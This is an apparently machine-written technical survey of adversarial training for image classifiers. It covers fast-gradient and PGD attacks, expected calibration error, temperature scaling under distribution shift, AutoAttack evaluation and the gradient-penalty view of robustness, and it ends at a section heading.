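# Adversarial training with fast-gradient perturbations: robustness, the loss surface and calibration under distribution shift

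## Confidence, calibration and shifted data

Adversarial training fits a neural network to inputs deliberately altered to raise its error. An image classifier, for example, learns from photographs whose pixel values have been shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its error. The method began as a defence against these altered inputs, called adversarial examples. Researchers later asked whether it also makes the network's probabilities more trustworthy, especially on data unlike its training data.

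### From an image to a probability

A classifier takes an input, such as one of the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection with ten classes of object), and returns one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called softmax turns the K logits z into K probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

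With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the network's adjustable parameters) and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

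The same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With the weights fixed, this gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each pixel value changed. To try to fool the model, an attacker uses this gradient to change the input in a way that increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, using only the sign of each entry in the gradient.

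An attack needs a limit, or it could replace the whole picture. Researchers set the limit with a norm, which measures the size of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest norm allowed is called the perturbation radius, epsilon. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under an l-infinity radius of 8/255, a common setting, each value may change by up to about 0.03, and if they all change by that much, the l2 norm of the change is about 1.74. The same epsilon therefore allows very different amounts of change under the two norms.

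### Calibration, and how to measure it

A model's confidence is only useful if it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration: among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p should be correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

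No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so the usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

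Here is the sum for an invented test of 100 images and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The ECE is 0.115. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. Over all 100 images, average confidence (0.765) exceeds accuracy (0.67) by only 0.095, because the underconfident bottom bin partly offsets the others. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin still can. The result therefore depends on where the bin edges fall, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift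 in image classification?*, add that small test sets make it even less reliable.

With 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An old five-layer network had an ECE of only 4.9%, though it was much less accurate. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. Training therefore rewards extra confidence whether or not accuracy on new images increases to match.

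ECE has a serious limitation, because a model can score a perfect zero without distinguishing between inputs. Suppose 10% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a model outputs "90% healthy" for every patient. It is right 90% of the time at confidence 0.9, so its ECE is zero, but it never detects a collapsed lung. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model that always returns the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, such a model gives every class 10% and is right 10% of the time.

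In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images tended to fall as they used larger perturbations in adversarial training. They remarked that this is to be expected, since uniform probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A low ECE therefore means little without the corresponding accuracy.

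### Proper scoring rules

One remedy is a score on which a constant forecast cannot get the best result. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses two proper scoring rules that recur throughout this literature. In the forms below, lower is better.

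Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy from training, averaged over test data. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the first of two classes occurs 70% of the time, forecasting it with probability 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. The expected Brier score, averaged over the two classes, is 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for either of the others.

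Both rules give the class-frequency model a poor score. With ten equally common classes, its NLL is 2.30. A model that gives 0.9 to its predicted class, is right 90% of the time, and spreads the remaining probability and its errors evenly over the other nine also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is about 0.54. Ovadia and colleagues explain the difference by decomposing the Brier score into uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels are. Reliability measures calibration error. Resolution measures how far forecasts for different inputs depart from the overall frequencies, so it is zero for the class-frequency model's constant forecast.

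Proper scores combine calibration with other aspects of prediction quality. A model can improve its NLL just by classifying more images correctly, so a better NLL alone does not establish better calibration. NLL and the Brier score also weigh mistakes differently. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, its NLL for that image is 6.9, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas the Brier score is bounded. The scale of the Brier score also varies between papers. Ovadia and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of classes, which caps the score at 0.2 for CIFAR-10, but their table gives a median of 0.425 for an ordinary network, so they evidently summed over classes instead.

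### Temperature scaling and why it can fail

If a network is overconfident, the simplest fix is to soften its probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. In the three-class example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, while T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. One chooses the T that minimizes NLL on held-out labelled data.

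This works well on test data of the same kind, even though it uses only a single number. Guo and colleagues reduced the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) also reports a drop, from 4.16% to 1.14%, for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best-fitting temperature, the cross-entropy on the held-out data equals the cross-entropy that the model's own probabilities imply. The probabilities become right on average for that data. The calculation uses no other data, and Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

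A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. In an invented example, a two-class model gives every clean image a confidence of 0.95 but classifies only 90% of them correctly. A temperature of 1.34 corrects this exactly. On foggy images, the model's raw confidence falls to 0.85 and its accuracy to 60%. The same temperature lowers confidence only to 0.78, and the correct temperature would be about 4.3. The temperature fitted on clean images no longer works because fog makes the model more overconfident.

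The same problem appears in real data, to varying degrees. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean data cut the median ECE from 12.7% to 4.9%, but the 75th-percentile ECE was still 18.0%. On an advertising dataset whose features they had randomly scrambled, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The problem also affects more recent models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained ones, on satellite and aerial pictures. They found that temperature scaling could not counteract the loss of calibration as simulated conditions worsened. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15% and the models remained overconfident.

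Temperature scaling can even adjust confidence in the wrong direction. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. Both networks were underconfident on the 202 validation images from the first collection, so the fitted temperatures were below 1. On the second collection, ECE barely changed, while average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, in one of them from 0.72 to 0.76. That rise is expected, because any temperature below 1 raises confidence on every input. The ECE result is more informative, but 202 images is a small sample for choosing a temperature.

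Two models may differ in ECE only because one is more confident overall. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore recommends comparing models after temperature scaling as well as before, to remove overall confidence as a confounder.

### Four kinds of test data

Most evidence on calibration under shift comes from two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. ImageNet-C starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Software damages each image in 15 ways:

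- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions it has not seen in training.

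Corrupted and adversarial images are both altered pictures with unchanged labels, but the alterations are chosen differently. An attacker computes an adversarial example against one particular model, looking for the worst case within a small radius. A corruption such as fog is the same for every model, and the benchmark score is an average. Kireev and colleagues note that common corruptions also lie very far from the clean image in any of these norms, well outside the radius on which adversarial training works. Any benefit of adversarial training on corrupted images must therefore come from something beyond resistance inside that radius.

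| Test data | Origin | Is the right answer among the model's classes? | Same images for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Held-out images from the training distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial | Clean images changed within a radius to raise one model's loss | Yes | No |
| Corrupted | Clean images with noise, blur, weather or digital damage | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown classes | Images of things the model has no label for | No | Yes |

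Images from classes absent from the training data need a measurement other than ECE. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives photographs of house numbers, every answer is wrong, so the ECE simply equals the average confidence. Ovadia and colleagues instead looked at how confident the networks were on such images, where confidence should be low. In their experiment with handwritten digits, most methods gave high confidence to images from a different dataset.

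Synthetic corruptions are convenient, but images from a new hospital scanner or a different country differ in ways no blur filter imitates. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic shifts may not carry over to realistic ones.

### Three claims to keep apart

Adversarial training is supposed to make models harder to fool. Robust accuracy measures this as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. It depends only on whether each predicted class is correct, so a model could resist every attack and still assign badly calibrated probabilities.

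A separate claim is that adversarial training makes models less confident. This concerns only average confidence, and dividing any network's logits by a temperature above 1 lowers that in a fraction of a second. Lower confidence helps when a model is overconfident, as models tend to be on shifted data, but it would have made the X-ray networks of Zhang and colleagues worse calibrated on their own validation images.

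The most important claim here is that adversarial training brings a network's confidence closer to the observed frequency of being right, without losing so much accuracy that the result is worthless. This claim does not follow from either of the other two. Kireev and colleagues trained networks with small l-infinity perturbations and tested them on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 16.6% to 10.8% and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 82.7%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 10.0% to 12.4%.

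## The fast gradient sign method and the first training experiment

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, in all the networks they studied, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image.

### Finding adversarial examples by search

For each image, they picked a wrong class and looked for the smallest change, measured by the l2 norm, that would make the network choose it. Pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a sum of two terms instead:

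$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\ \text{wrong class})$$

Here r is the change, L is the loss, and c sets the weight on the size of the change. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that computes many gradients in sequence, and repeated the search for different values of c. Finding a single adversarial example therefore took many passes through the network.

Most of their measurements come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. An average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) was enough to make a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Even noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

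The changes also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, computed adversarial examples for one and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but spread densely through the space of possible images, like the rational numbers among the reals.

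The same paper contains an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them, and mixed them into the training data. A small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by itself and about 1.3% for dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. The search for adversarial examples took so much computation that further experiments were difficult.

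### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which is that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Take a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. Adding a change η to the input adds w · η to the sum. If no input may change by more than epsilon, the sum rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by epsilon and every input with a negative weight goes down by epsilon. With n inputs and weights of average absolute size m, the total rise is

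$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Suppose a two-class logistic model for MNIST has 784 weights of average size 0.1 (an invented figure). If each pixel changes by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, the weighted sum of the pixels can move by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92. An image with a sum of 2, which the model turns into a probability of 0.88, could drop to a sum of −1.92 and a probability of 0.13. If each pixel changes by 0.25 (epsilon = 0.25), the sum can move by 19.6.

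Random changes are much weaker than adversarial ones because their effects mostly cancel. If all 784 weights have size 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the sum typically moves by about 0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times less than under the adversarial change. This fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate random noise larger than the adversarial changes that fool them.

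In this formula, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same size. If a model for larger images has proportionally smaller weights, the effect stays constant. The argument shows that a linear model can have adversarial examples when it has enough inputs, but how vulnerable a particular model is depends on its weights.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately use nearly linear parts in them because these are easier to train. One common example is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Another is the maxout unit, which returns the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

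"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives evidence that this near-linearity matters. It plots the logits of a maxout network as one MNIST image is moved steadily along an adversarial direction. The logits are nearly piecewise linear in epsilon, the size of the perturbation. The wrong answers persist over a wide range of epsilon, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets.

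Goodfellow and colleagues also compared different models' mistakes on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point, matched the maxout network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. This supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models share a linear component, although the researchers acknowledge that this does not explain every shared mistake.

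### One step along the sign of the gradient

If the loss is nearly linear around an image, there is no need for a long search. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \eta \cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct class and g for the gradient with respect to the input. The task is to make η · g as large as possible while keeping every entry of η between −epsilon and epsilon. Each entry contributes separately to the sum, so the best choice is +epsilon where the gradient is positive and −epsilon where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

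$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

The l2 version, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) defines it, is the fast gradient method (FGM). A limit on the Euclidean length of the change ties the entries together, so the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length epsilon:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For example, if three pixels have gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and epsilon is 0.1, FGSM changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.08. FGM changes them by about (0.091, −0.037, 0.018), for a predicted rise of about 0.055. FGSM changes every pixel by the full epsilon, however small its gradient, while FGM changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

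Both formulas are optimal only for the linear approximation. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, but in a deep network the gradient can change direction along the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, note that FGSM needs much less computation than the L-BFGS search but usually succeeds less often. On ImageNet, FGSM gave error rates of about 63% to 69% for radii between 2/255 and 32/255.

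On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set epsilon to 0.25, which changes each pixel by more than four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small network. Goodfellow's group considered this fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a person can still read the altered digits. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of these images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with rescaled pixel values and epsilon = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong classes an average probability of 96.6%.

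### Training on FGSM examples

With such a cheap attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples throughout training. They replaced the ordinary loss with a mixture:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\, L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g),\ y)$$

They set α to 0.5 in all experiments, so clean and adversarial images counted equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. The equal mixture later became standard in CleverHans, a software library of attacks and defences, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

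One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of clean images with their correct labels.
2. Run the network on them and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Add epsilon times the sign of that gradient to each image, and keep the original label.
4. Compute the loss on the clean images and on the altered ones, and average the two.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce this average.
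6. Move to the next batch and compute new adversarial examples against the updated network.

Step 6 distinguishes this method from adding a fixed set of altered images to the data. As the weights change, old adversarial examples may stop working, so they have to be recomputed. But the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so each weight update doesn't account for how the attack will change in response. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that avoid this problem, but these improved clean accuracy less.

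FGSM training adds roughly one forward and backward pass per batch to the one that ordinary training makes. *Make Some Noise* (2022) counts two in total, one for the attack and one for the weight update. The mixed loss can also be computed with two, because a single backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) points out. The pass over the clean images can provide both the attack and the clean half of the update, and a second pass over the altered images provides the rest.

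### Results on MNIST

Adversarial training first improved accuracy on clean digits. It lowered the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, about as much as such a count varies by chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also began using the error on adversarial validation images to choose the number of passes through the data, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off and the adversarial error had not. After retraining on all 60,000 images, four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. This gap of about 36 test images is more convincing than the gap of ten in the first experiment. The 0.782% average was the best result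 reported for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although Goodfellow and colleagues call it statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

Resistance to the attack improved much more, with the error on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, while the original network misclassified 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained one.

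A control experiment tested whether training on any altered images would make a network resistant, using maxout networks and random noise of the same maximum size. For one network, each pixel changed by exactly epsilon, up or down at random, and for another, by a random amount between −epsilon and epsilon. Neither network became resistant, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. An ensemble of twelve ordinarily trained maxout networks did no better against an attack on the whole ensemble, and still misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples made for only one member.

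The table gives the errors on FGSM examples with epsilon = 0.25.

| Model | Error | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, random-sign noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not reported |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not reported |
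| Maxout, adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The generative model had an error of only 0.88% on clean images but 97.5% under attack, which is strong evidence against the idea that learning what real digits look like would protect a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried penalizing the absolute size of the first layer's weights. Even a small penalty of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training images, and smaller penalties did not help on test images.

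### Confidence on the remaining mistakes

The trained network made far fewer mistakes but was still highly confident when it made them. These figures give a rough estimate of how much its calibration improved under this attack. The ordinary network classified 10.6% of attacked images correctly, and its confidence on the mistakes alone brings its average over all attacked images to at least 87%, so its ECE on these images was over 76 percentage points. The trained network classified 82.1% correctly, and its average confidence can't have exceeded its accuracy by more than 14.6 points, which is its error rate multiplied by its confidence on mistakes.

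Most of that improvement came from the model making fewer mistakes. Its average confidence on the mistakes it still made fell only from 97.6% to 81.4%, which gives a user little warning that an answer is wrong.

The RBF network misclassified more than half of the attacked images, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. A softmax over ten classes always gives a top probability of at least 10%, so the RBF network must have scored each class separately, and its confidence isn't directly comparable with that of the other networks. Still, a user could reject most of the attacked images by looking for the drop in confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues could not build a good classifier from RBF units, because the units generalize poorly and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

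The paper also includes an early test on images that belong to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a class received a probability above 0.5. An ordinary maxout network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. Training a maxout network on noise images reduced its error on them to zero, but noise images with an added FGSM step could still fool it.

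### Later checks on the first experiment

Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the 2014 network two years later and found a flaw in the test. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds can contain information about that label, which a network trained on such patterns can learn to use. They call this label leaking. At epsilon = 0.3, it accounted for 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few to explain the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where networks became more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images.

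The improvement on clean images did not carry over to ImageNet either. Kurakin and colleagues trained a large network with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset such as MNIST but can hurt when it still makes many mistakes on its training data.

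Accuracy on one-step examples with a radius of 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, but the trained network classified only 3.0% of examples correctly when the attack took several smaller steps. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute such early successes to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer helps an attacker find the adversarial examples that still exist.

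### The worst case within a radius

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated what adversarial training should achieve without reference to any particular attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximization problem is to find the change δ within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimization problem is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If an image's worst-case loss is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no attack within the radius can succeed. FGSM training fits this scheme and handles the inner problem by treating the loss as linear and taking one step.

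To solve the inner problem more accurately, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the radius and repeats a small signed step of size s:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + s\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\bigr)$$

If a step moves a pixel more than epsilon from its original value, the projection Π sets it to the nearest allowed value. PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM would continue in a straight line. Kurakin and colleagues had already used the basic iterative method, a similar attack without the random start.

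PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, and none was much higher than the rest. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with significantly higher loss. The experiment does not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradients rarely lead to.

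"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained networks only on projected gradient descent (PGD) examples. For MNIST it used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, and for CIFAR-10 a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Networks needed much more capacity for this than for ordinary classification. Very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

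The method also takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the factor as T + 1 for training with T attack steps, or eight for seven-step PGD. The exact factor depends on how one counts. For ten steps and a loss that compares outputs on clean and attacked images, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates about nine times the usual computation, partly because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights. The main reason to keep using one-step training is that it takes less computation, despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists FGSM but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD.

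### What counts as a serious test

A failed attack may mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. The 2014 network's 17.9% error is therefore a lower bound on its error at that radius, since a better attack could find adversarial examples that one FGSM step misses. PGD is a harder test, but it can also miss adversarial examples, sometimes because the network is overconfident.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that a network can look robust to PGD partly because its logits are large. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the gradient vanished in this way. Dividing the logits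 by a constant, as in temperature scaling, made the attack far more effective without changing any of the network's predictions on clean images.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and uses the cross-entropy loss
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
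- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The networks of Mądry and colleagues lost comparatively little:

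| Attack | MNIST accuracy, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

The first four rows are from Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein tested versions with slightly different clean accuracy, 98.5% and 87.1%, so the small final drop on each dataset is approximate. The large gap between FGSM and the other attacks on CIFAR-10 shows how much a one-step test can overstate the robustness of even a network trained to resist stronger attacks.

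Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models, still relies on it, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*. But a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to a new defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites an earlier checklist that also asks for adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence being tested. Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, also mention criticisms that AutoAttack can alter images enough to make the changes easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

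Scionis and colleagues found that newer combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they tested. They also object to ranking models at a single radius. When they used a different l2 radius from RobustBench's standard one on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

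## What theory predicts for the loss and the probabilities

When the radius epsilon is small, the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimizes is close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large gradients.

### The worst-case loss as a gradient penalty

In the linear approximation behind FGSM, a change δ raises the loss by δ · g, where g is the input gradient. Under an l-infinity limit, the largest possible rise is epsilon times the sum of the absolute entries of g, which is the l1 norm. Under an l2 limit, it is epsilon times the Euclidean length of g. This gives

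$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1, \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$$

The three-pixel gradient from the previous section has an l1 norm of 0.8 and an l2 norm of about 0.55. Multiplying these norms by epsilon gives the rises in loss predicted there for FGSM and FGM, respectively.

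Adversarial training with a small radius is therefore roughly ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the gradient. In the equal mixture of clean and adversarial images that Goodfellow and colleagues used, only half the loss carries the penalty, so its weight is epsilon/2. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved the correspondence between adversarial training and gradient penalties in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They also noted that the l2 version is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

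Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, one-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD examples. At matching strengths, the penalty and the one-step examples produced networks with almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. PGD training gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But they measured vulnerability with changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common radius of 8/255, so the experiment supports the approximation mainly for small attacks.

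The approximation stops working when the gradient changes noticeably within the radius. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that the error has a simple bound if the loss is smooth. If the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the standard bound is λ/2 times the squared l2 length of the perturbation. An l2 radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.005λ. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an l2 length of up to 1.74, which gives a bound of about 1.5λ, about 300 times as large. The value of λ in a trained network has to be measured.

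The gradient penalty also helps show how vulnerability depends on image size. Goodfellow and colleagues expected vulnerability to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that standard initialization gives units with more inputs smaller weights, so the l1 norm of the gradient grows only with the square root of d. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side, trained networks still followed the square-root pattern. With stronger PGD training, this dependence weakened and eventually no longer held.

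### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

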